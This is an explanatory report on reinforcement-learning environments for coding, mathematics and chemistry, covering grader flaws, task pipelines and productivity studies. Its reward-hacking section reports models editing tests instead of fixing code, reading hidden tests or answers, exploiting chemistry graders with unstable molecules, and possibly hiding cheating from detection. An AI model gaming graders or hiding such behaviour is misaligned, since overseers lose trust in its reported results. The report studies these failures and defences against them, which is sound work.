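Audits of tests mostly check whether a repair works, but maintainers also have to read and maintain the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written repairs to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The repairs covered 95 problems and came from five models, the newest from September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each repair.

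The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After the adjustment, about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher when graded by the tests than when graded by the maintainers.

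METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success was judged by tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. These estimates are rough because few SWE-bench Verified tasks differ greatly in length, but the estimates were higher with tests for all five models.

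By the maintainers' standard, the tests pass a far larger share of bad work than the grader in the worked example does. Suppose 60 of 100 repairs pass the tests and half of those, 30, are good enough to merge. If no good repair fails the tests, the other 70 repairs are not good enough, and the tests pass 30 of them, a false-positive rate of 43%. The maintainers' standard counts poor style as bad work, which may be too harsh for a short program that nobody will edit again.

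METR warns against taking the results as a limit on what the models can do. A human contributor normally gets feedback and can try again, but the models had one attempt. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run on a pull request.

METR's figure for false negatives is compatible with OpenAI's audit, though the two appear to conflict. METR assumed that a repair which failed the tests would also fail the review. In a small check of this assumption, it found only 1 problem in 27 where the tests had rejected a repair that maintainers would accept. The results can differ because METR did not choose these repairs at random, and OpenAI looked for faults where they were most likely to be.

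### What tests leave out

The maintainers rejected some repairs because they did not fix the fault or because they broke other code. Better tests could catch many of these. They rejected others because the code was too long or did not follow the project's conventions, which is harder to test.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows how much work can remain after the tests pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as they were. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that these four would each need another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours. The sample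 is tiny and the model is old, so the study is better evidence of which faults occur than of how often they occur.

A change can also do what the report asked and still cause problems for other programs. *SWE-Gate* (2026) collects requirements that maintainers added during reviews. In one example, a repair must leave certain extra fields out of a program's output, and a test can check this. The maintainers also require that software written for the old output format keep working, which that test does not check. Once someone writes down requirements like this, they can be tested, so developers can add tests for some of what maintainers require and existing tests miss.

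*How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) lists parts of the job that are harder to grade. A customer may have only a vague idea of what the software should do. Code may work today but be hard to change next year. An early choice, such as how to store the data, may be almost impossible to reverse later. All three authors work at Mechanize, a company that aims to build better training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that current ones are inadequate. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees similarly said that many solutions may pass the tests but some make better engineering trade-offs.

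A maintainer's approval isn't a perfect measure either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes that AI agents made to speed up software. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower on its main workload. A developer who used merges as the reward would therefore reinforce some bad work.

Another problem is that tasks with thorough tests may not be typical of software work. METR notes that they may have a clearer scope than most, and the human repairs in its maintainer study changed about 17 lines on average. Erdil and colleagues say that the training environments of 2025 often lacked common tools and ways to work with several other people. Better tests for small repairs would not give models practice with these. Barber and Denain report that some builders have since moved towards more realistic settings, in which the model also uses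 a code editor and a task tracker.

### Reward hacking

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes reward hacking by a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the code.

A high reward is more likely to come from hacking the grader when the task is hard. If one attempt in a group of 64 finds a way around the grader and the other 63 fail honestly, the GRPO formula gives the hack an advantage of +7.94, and no honest attempt earns a high reward to compete with it. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model can alter its own grader, it learns to hack most readily if honest attempts rarely earn rewards. But in one experiment, only two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement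 learning alone.

Reward hacking also makes it difficult to measure what a model can do. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model that it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. In some attempts, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found the expected answer in hidden source code. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

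| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the middle row is very wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

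METR could read the attempts afterwards and decide how to count them, but an automatic grader used during training counts any hack it misses as a success.

Barber and Denain write that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. The June result shows that this progress has not been steady, although METR notes that cheating rates also depend on how the instructions are worded. METR also warns that future models might cheat less visibly because they have learned to avoid detection, so a lower measured rate would not necessarily mean less cheating.

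### How environment builders guard against it

Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". A founder said that checking whether a grader can be hacked takes many rounds of revision.

A model can earn a high reward by copying a solution, so builders have to keep the answer out of its reach. A code repository may contain later versions that already fix the fault, and the solution may also be online. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a site that ranks AI models, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Removing the later history and blocking internet access prevents this kind of copying.

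Before training begins, builders can also look for ways to fool the grader. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports finding wrong repairs that pass the tests in 23 of 100 tasks from a revised version of SWE-bench Pro. For each confirmed case, the auditors added a test that the wrong repair fails and a known correct repair passes. They tried the same with 324 wrong repairs from another collection, SWE-smith, and succeeded with 290.

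The second condition matters because stricter tests can reject good work. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close such gaps rejected the correct repair. But an automatic procedure that ran each new test before accepting it repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable tasks for only $3.60. In a separate set of agent tasks, improved graders cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the rate of legitimate success.

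During training, developers have to watch for hacks they did not anticipate. Patel and AJ attribute a large reduction in reward hacking in Anthropic's Claude 4 models in 2025 to monitoring, better environments and clearer rewards. Automatic detectors are still unreliable, especially when the hack looks like an ordinary solution.

A developer can also use a slower, more trustworthy grader for part of the training. In the arithmetic grader experiments, researchers replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one on some steps. Replacing it on every tenth step was enough when the faulty grader alone would only have stalled progress. Preventing a collapse required replacing it on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick.

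## Why did mathematics and software engineering come first?

OpenAI trained o1, the first of the current reasoning models, on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. A researcher told Barber and Denain that work on training environments began with these two fields and that they still have the most environments. Both fields had graders before anyone wanted to train an AI with them, because competition problems come with answer keys and software projects come with tests, however imperfect. The two fields differ far more in how valuable they are to automate.

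### Ease of training and economic value

Most mathematics problems need no environment, so nobody has to install software or reset anything between attempts. The model reads the question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, which a program compares with the correct one. But few customers pay to have competition problems solved. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a source of demand, and another said that the tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

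Software takes more preparation because each task needs a container, but setting one up takes so little work that a coding environment often serves only one task. The market is also very large. For example, if a million developers each earn $100,000 a year, their wages total $100 billion, and saving 1% of their time would be worth $1 billion a year.

| | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
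| Environment | Usually none | A container, cheap to copy |
| Grader | Answer key, or a program that checks formal proofs | The project's tests |
| Source of tasks | Competitions and textbooks | Past changes to public code |
| Direct market | Small | Very large |
| What the grader can miss | Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer | Code that works but is hard to maintain |

Mathematics came early despite its small market because laboratories could test training methods on it at little expense. Software was nearly as easy to train on and worth far more, and demand for coding tasks has stayed strong. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and for that reason expected tasks in office software to grow quickly. These two fields and a handful of interviews suggest that ease of training affects where laboratories start and economic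 value affects where they keep spending, but they are too little evidence to establish a general rule.

### Turning old code changes into tasks

Software also has a huge archive of finished work that programs can turn into tasks: the past changes in public repositories, often with the reports that prompted them. Suppose that a developer fixed the delivery charge for empty orders two years ago and added a test for it in the same pull request. A pipeline can make a task from this change in five steps:

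1. Separate the repair from the new test.
2. Restore the code from just before the repair and install it in a container with its libraries.
3. Run the new test, which should fail because the fault is still there.
4. Apply the developer's repair and run the test again. It should now pass, which shows that the task has a solution.
5. Save the container without the repair. The model receives the old code and the fault report, and the test becomes the grader.

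In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process. They began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories, mostly written in Python. They removed those that, for example, included no tests or changed more than 15 files, which left about 153,400. To install the old code, they had a language model read each project's setup files, write installation instructions and correct them using the error messages. This worked for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. The final collection has 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original pull requests.

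Badertdinov and colleagues had too many tasks for people to check each one, so they trained a model on human judgements to predict whether a task's tests were sound. The model was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. The pipeline was therefore much better at producing tasks in bulk than at judging their tests.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order by first installing a current version of each project and then adding bugs to the code. A language model made some of the bugs by rewriting a function or undoing an old pull request, and a simple program made others by removing a condition or changing an operator. The researchers kept a bug if it made at least one previously passing test fail, as 50.1% of the candidates did. This gave them 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's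 time.

That is less than three cents per task, but the total includes written fault reports for only 10,000 of the bugs. At the reported 2.54 cents each, reports for the rest would add about $1,000. Tasks from the same project share an environment, so the collection needs only 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that a separate environment for every task would have taken 50 to 150 terabytes.

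More recent pipelines use AI agents for more of the work. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE, in which one agent installs the project, another writes tests and a third writes the task description. Writing new tests lets the pipeline use code changes that came without tests, although tests written by language models often reject correct repairs. The third agent sees the tests, so it can mention any new function name they require. This addresses the fault that OpenAI found most often in SWE-bench Verified.

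| Collection | Starting material | Tasks | Yield | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (2024) | Fault reports from 11 projects | about 2,400 | – | 6 terabytes |
| SWE-smith (2025) | Artificial bugs in 128 projects | 50,137 | 50.1% | $1,360, 20 hours of labour, 295 gigabytes |
| SWE-rebench (2025) | 450,000 pull requests | 21,336 | 4.7% | – |
| SWE-Next (2026) | 102,582 past changes | 2,308 | 2.2% | 30 hours of processing, 639 gigabytes |
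| Scale-SWE (2026) | 6 million pull requests | 100,000 | 1.7% | – |

Few real changes yield usable tasks, as *SWE-Next* (2026) also found, but the archive is so large that this hardly matters. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training software agents, credits a later project, SWE-Universe, with showing that about a million such tasks are feasible.

A high yield doesn't make the tasks more useful, either. When Yang and colleagues asked a language model to insert a bug, 56% of the candidates were usable, compared with 34% when it undid an old pull request. For each kind of artificial bug, they trained a small model on the same number of successful attempts. The model trained on undone pull requests solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while the one trained on inserted bugs solved 5.7%.

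Larger collections have helped models improve, though the results are hard to compare because the starting models differ. A model trained on 491 successful attempts from SWE-Gym scored 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Another model, trained on 5,016 attempts from SWE-smith, gained 33.4 percentage points and reached 40.2%. Zhao and colleagues used 71,498 attempts and report a rise from 22% to 64%, although their introduction gives 60% in one place.

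All three teams trained their models to imitate successful attempts, which came from stronger models for SWE-smith and Scale-SWE. The gains therefore show that the tasks produce useful examples, but not how much reinforcement learning would add. Developers also use these collections for reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pool of candidate tasks that combines tasks from seven public collections, including SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and Scale-SWE, with the team's own tasks and others bought from vendors.

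### Plentiful text and developers as first users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) write in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that software became an early use of language models because training data was plentiful and code is structured. Pretraining on that code also gave models the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs.

The people who build AI models also write software all day, so they can try a new model on their own work and recognise its mistakes. Companies with many users can also build training tasks from customer data, and Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. One researcher told them that a very heavy user of a coding agent may know better than an AI researcher what the models can almost do. Mistakes are also fairly easy to correct, since developers record each change separately and can reverse it.

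AI companies adopted their own tools quickly. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code by October 2024, and a September 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that the share at his company was 70–90%. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Both companies sell coding models, and nobody outside them has confirmed the figures.

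### Where the two fields stand in late 2026

In mathematics, models have nearly exhausted the hardest tests with checkable answers. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June.

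Mathematicians mostly need proofs, which can't be checked against an answer key. One solution is to write them in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, but the company says the results without them could contain errors. People will have to check those results by reading the proofs. Even where a Lean proof exists, someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

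Software has no test of similar standing. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and Epoch AI later rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026. METR's tasks are also becoming too short. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours and considers measurements above that length unreliable. Models can clearly do a lot of well-specified programming, but the benchmarks do not measure how much more software people get as a result.

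### Writing code and delivering software

Demirer and colleagues measured this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They then compared how the two developers' output changed. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while the agents in the last column write and edit code alongside the developer. A commit is a recorded set of changes, and a release is a version of the software published for use.

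| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The paper's headline figures are a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases. Both figures sum the effects of successive generations of tools. The commit figure also includes 34% from autonomous agents, which can't publish releases.

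Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a program for making containers, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Even if busy periods caused that entire increase, most of the increase with agents would remain. The results for releases are less certain because they exclude the many developers who had published none in the weeks before adoption.

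Demirer and colleagues explain the falling percentages with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They fitted two numbers to the autocomplete results: a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that this output is a poor replacement for human work. In the standard formula for such a process, these values give

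$$\text{output of a stage} = \left(0.75\,x^{-3} + 0.25\,h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *x* is the output of the previous stage and *h* is the human work at this stage, both relative to their levels before AI. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so *x* = 3.28. If human work stays the same (*h* = 1), the next stage grows by about 55%, close to the measured 51% for files. Applying the formula four more times gives an increase of about 9% in releases.

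Unlimited code would also raise releases by only about 9% in this model, because the human work at later stages would still limit them. The agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with some of the later stages. The formula is a simplification, but it shows why a tool that only writes code faster soon stops increasing software output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one of those later stages at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. If everyone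 had responded to the target by splitting their work into 10% more pull requests, the subtraction would have removed that 10%.

Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the main estimate, AI accounts for a factor of 1.46 of this increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and grew further with use. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

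The company's developers produced pull requests faster than people could review them. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would miss code that works and is hard to maintain.

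He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories. Its spending on one of these tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

The two studies also differ on why the gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because output among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. In the other study, He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but they could not isolate the effect of new models. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. If better models caused most of the growth, further training should extend it, whereas growth from experience depends more on how people learn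 to use the tools.

Neither study measures the value of the finished software. Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of it in four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that people still have to do because AI isn't good at them.

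### Could software engineering be both first and last?

Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize sells training environments, argue that software engineering may be among the first office jobs that AI begins to automate and among the last that it automates completely. In May 2025, they expected AI to write most lines of code soon, but not to eliminate most of the jobs immediately. People already write only a tiny fraction of the instructions that processors run, because programs called compilers generate the rest. A web page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls took a lot of custom code in 2000 and only a few lines by 2025, yet employment of software engineers grew over that period.

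As AI writes more of the code, they expect engineers to spend more time deciding what the software should do, planning and testing it, and coordinating with other teams. They count the occupation as fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. That would require an AI that can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, and AI could take over much other office work before then.

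The company that He and colleagues studied fits the first half of this argument. By April 2026, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Yet total pull requests had grown faster than pull requests per developer, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of them may have been managers who had previously written little code, and one growing company is weak evidence about employment elsewhere.

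The claim that software engineering may be automated last is weaker. It is based on the occupation's hardest remaining duties, but other office jobs have such duties too. Accountants, for example, also have clients who don't know exactly what they want. Software engineering would come later than accounting only if its last duties were harder to automate, and Erdil and colleagues do not show that they are. People may not keep even those duties for long. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its code review to AI within months.

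## Why are chemistry and other physical work harder?

A failed chemical reaction uses up ingredients and leaves equipment to clean, and its result may take a day to arrive and can be hard to interpret. A developer whose software repair fails can delete the container and start another from the same image. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow and costly and answers only part of the question.

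### One attempt at a synthesis

Cell-free protein synthesis is a way of making a protein without growing living cells. A chemist breaks open bacteria, mixes their contents (the lysate) with DNA that encodes the protein, and adds salts, sugars and other ingredients. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design such mixtures for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The goal was to make a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the procedure in enough detail to follow one mixture:

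1. GPT-5 proposes a list of ingredients and amounts. A program checks that the laboratory stocks the ingredients and that the volumes fit.
2. Staff prepare the lysate. They grow bacteria overnight, ferment them in a larger vessel, wash the cells three times, freeze and thaw them, break them open and remove the debris. One batch serves many attempts.
3. Robots dispense the ingredients into one well of a plate with 384 wells. The mixture has a volume of 20 microlitres, less than a drop.
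4. The plate stays at 30°C, normally for 20 hours.
5. An instrument measures how brightly the protein glows, and a program converts the brightness into a concentration.

The 20 hours in step 4 allow only about one training step a day, however many plates run at once. Nobody can reset the well afterwards, so the next attempt needs fresh ingredients and may start from a slightly different state. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, and others went into a different machine for 6 hours. Ginkgo's staff also improved the lysate partway through the project.

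The ingredients are cheap at this scale. The best published mixture at the time cost $1,676 per litre, or about three cents for 20 microlitres. Plates, equipment and staff add much more. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. If a whole plate counts as one experiment and costs $500, each of its 78 mixtures costs about $6.

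Identical mixtures also gave different results, with a standard deviation that at first could exceed 40% of the mean. Staff diluted some solutions and replaced ingredients that formed solids, which cut the typical figure to 17%. Averaging four copies halves this to 8.5%. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 12% (8.5% × √2), so one mixture has to be roughly 24% better than another to stand out clearly. GRPO would amplify this noise because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group. Even if all the mixtures in a group were equally good, it would turn the random differences between them into advantages as large as those from real differences.

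Even a reward based on a real measurement can fail to represent performance under other conditions. Smith and colleagues made their final comparison in two-millilitre tubes, where mixtures probably get more oxygen than in small plates. Among six of their best mixtures, the one with the lowest cost per gram in tubes produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre there, but only 0.29 in 384-well plates, the lowest of the six. The mixture that did best in the plates, with 0.78, came fifth in tubes. Six of the best mixtures are a poor sample for judging how well the two measurements agree in general, and the plate results varied a lot. Still, a model trained only on plate results would learn to make mixtures that do well in plates, whether or not they do well in tubes.

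This reaction is fairly safe, but in other areas of chemistry, a model that tried thousands of bad ideas would sometimes combine substances that explode or give off poisonous gas. A laboratory therefore has to filter the proposals before it runs them, which limits what the model can try.

### Which parts of the job need a bench?

Chemists do much of their work at a computer. They read papers, choose a molecule to make, plan the reactions that produce it, program equipment and interpret measurements. At the bench, they prepare ingredients, load and clean machines, and deal with blockages and spills.

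Some of the computer work is almost as suitable for training as software. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, setting up an experiment on a robot can take weeks, because a scientist who knows the chemistry and an engineer who knows the robot have to work out the steps together. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* describes AutoLabs, a system that turns a scientist's goal into instructions for the robot. A program can check whether such instructions are valid without running them. Ginkgo's checks worked well enough that only 2 of the 480 plates in the main experiment had fundamental design flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well.

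Checking whether a valid experiment is worth running is much harder. In the early rounds, Smith and colleagues had a language model act as a senior scientist to criticise and score GPT-5's designs, then used the scores to choose between designs. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and the researchers could not establish that the scores predicted anything. Developing the measurement also takes bench work. Medra, a company that sells laboratory automation for this purpose, says that this development often takes months.

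Developers can reduce bench work by calculating an experiment's result, automating the laboratory, or using the results of past experiments.

### Replacing the experiment with a calculation

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, took the first approach with ether0, a language model with 24 billion parameters. FutureHouse trained the model with GRPO on 640,730 problems (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*). Every answer is a molecule or a reaction, which the model writes as a line of text. In most of the training, the reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and passed the grader, and 0 otherwise.

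| Task | What the grader checks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule from a name, description, fragment or formula | Whether the structure fits | about 297,000 |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | Solubility predicted by another model, and limits on how much the molecule may change | about 116,000 |
| Identify a natural substance from its formula and origin | Similarity to the known structure | about 74,000 |
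| Propose a one-step reaction that makes a given molecule | Whether the ingredients are on sale, and the product predicted by another model | about 67,000 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | The recorded product | about 61,000 |
| Choose the molecule with a given property, such as a smell or low toxicity | The measured answer | about 16,000 |

Because ether0's training didn't need a laboratory, it could run as fast as the software allowed. In the final phase of training, ether0 made about 1.33 million attempts in four days on 384 graphics processors. Ginkgo's laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, so ether0 made roughly 1,700 times as many attempts per day.

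The training worked well on the tasks it covered. After 46,000 training examples, ether0 predicted reaction products with 70% accuracy. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, reached 64.1% on the same test. On all open-answer tasks, ether0 did better than the general models of early 2025 and four chemistry experts, although the experts could not look anything up. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 50.1%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 52.2%.

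These scores partly measure agreement with other models. For the solubility tasks, nobody measured the solubility of the new molecules. The Molecular Transformer graded the proposed reactions, although it had got more than a third of the products wrong in the comparison above. Its error rate may differ on these reactions because they were of other kinds, but ether0 could receive a reward for any reaction that the Molecular Transformer wrongly predicted would work. The grader also did not check the reaction's yield, how to purify the product or whether the reaction was safe to run.

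The model also found ways to exploit the calculations. When a task required a certain number of oxygen atoms, it inserted peroxides, which are often unstable. To raise the predicted solubility, it added hydrazines, some of which are used as rocket fuel. Hand-written rules and machine-learning filters did not stop this. Narayanan and colleagues then listed the rings and small fragments found in molecules that chemists had already made, and rejected any answer that contained a ring or fragment not on the list. This worked much better, but it also rules out useful molecules with new rings or fragments. The model still used nitro groups too often, so for the last 50 steps the researchers added a bonus for avoiding them and other undesirable features.

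A calculation can replace an experiment only where people already understand the chemistry well enough to calculate the result. No accurate calculation existed for some properties, such as smell, so FutureHouse had to use multiple-choice questions about molecules that people had already measured. The model could not propose its own molecules for these tasks because there was no way to score them.

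Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by AI researchers, plans to combine calculations with experiments. Kourabi and Patel describe a system in which the model tests ideas in increasingly accurate simulators and sends the most promising ones to a physical laboratory, whose results provide the reward. This would require fewer experiments, but a good idea that scored poorly in an inaccurate simulator would never reach the laboratory.

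### Automating the laboratory

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders, including candidate materials for batteries. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them in furnaces and examine the product by X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* reports that the laboratory cost $2 million and can process up to 200 samples a day with three robotic arms and eight furnaces.

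In November 2023, the A-Lab's developers published a paper in *Nature* on 17 days of continuous operation. According to the abstract, the lab had made 41 new compounds of the 58 it attempted. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the reported products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was a new material. They argued that automatic analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable. They also objected that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, although different elements often share positions in real materials. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with shared positions.

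Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had already replied to an earlier version of the criticism with more data, which he said confirmed that the laboratory had made the compounds. Chemistry World reports that he accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but said that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, the A-Lab's researchers explained that "novel" meant missing from their databases, which were incomplete. They inspected the X-ray patterns by hand and found that 12% of the identifications were wrong. *Nature* later published a correction.

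Twelve per cent of 41 is about five compounds, far fewer than the critics rejected, partly because the two sides were counting different things. The 12% concerns whether a sample contained the stated compound, whereas Leeman and colleagues also asked whether anyone had made the material before. The defence that the compounds were missing from certain databases is a weak answer to that second question, because a compound missing from those databases could still have been made before.

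The dispute matters for training because the X-ray analysis would be the grader. If a developer rewarded a model whenever the software reported a new compound, the model could earn rewards by proposing more ordered versions of known materials, because the two have almost the same X-ray patterns. The software would make the same mistake each time, so the errors would not cancel out.

Automated laboratories still need people. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that the A-Lab now works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but its robots often can't recover when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The system alerts a graduate student, who looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

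OpenAI and Ginkgo's project had a clearer measure of success than the A-Lab did. Its cheapest mixture made protein for $422 per gram, about 40% less than the best published mixture ($698), and produced 27% more protein per litre. The researchers took the older mixture's results from the published paper, so some of the improvement may come from differences between the laboratories. Before the fourth of the six rounds, the researchers also improved the lysate and the DNA, gave GPT-5 access to the internet and data analysis tools, and showed it the paper about the older mixture. Performance then jumped, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the jump came from these changes and how much from what GPT-5 had learned from earlier results.

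Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and ran the reactions in tubes by hand. They also tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins. It made enough of six of them to see in a standard test, so a mixture that works well for one protein may need more work for another.

Smith and colleagues describe GPT-5 reading the results of each round to design the next, rather than having its weights trained on them. They argue that the laboratory produces enough data to support reinforcement learning. Its 36,000 mixtures would fill about 35 training steps of 1,024 attempts each, compared with the 10,400 steps in DeepSeek's experiment. That might be enough to improve a model on this one procedure, especially with a method that reuses old attempts, but it is very little for chemistry in general.

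Other automated laboratories vary greatly in speed. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives a figure for a company that makes new alloys. Recursion, a drug discovery company, photographs cells after exposing them to different treatments.

| Laboratory | One attempt | Attempts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Radical AI | Make and examine an alloy | over 25 |
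| A-Lab | Make and examine a powder | up to 200 |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Test a mixture for making protein | about 200 on average |
| Recursion | Treat and photograph cells | up to about 314,000 |

Recursion's figure is my own conversion of 2.2 million experiments a week.

It reaches this speed by using plates with 1,536 wells and repeating the same kind of procedure with different treatments. Kourabi and Patel likewise expect laboratory automation to improve mainly by restricting what each laboratory does. This approach is therefore limited in breadth as well as speed. A model can get plenty of practice at the procedure the robots repeat, but a new kind of experiment may need new equipment and months of preparation.

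### Learning from past experiments

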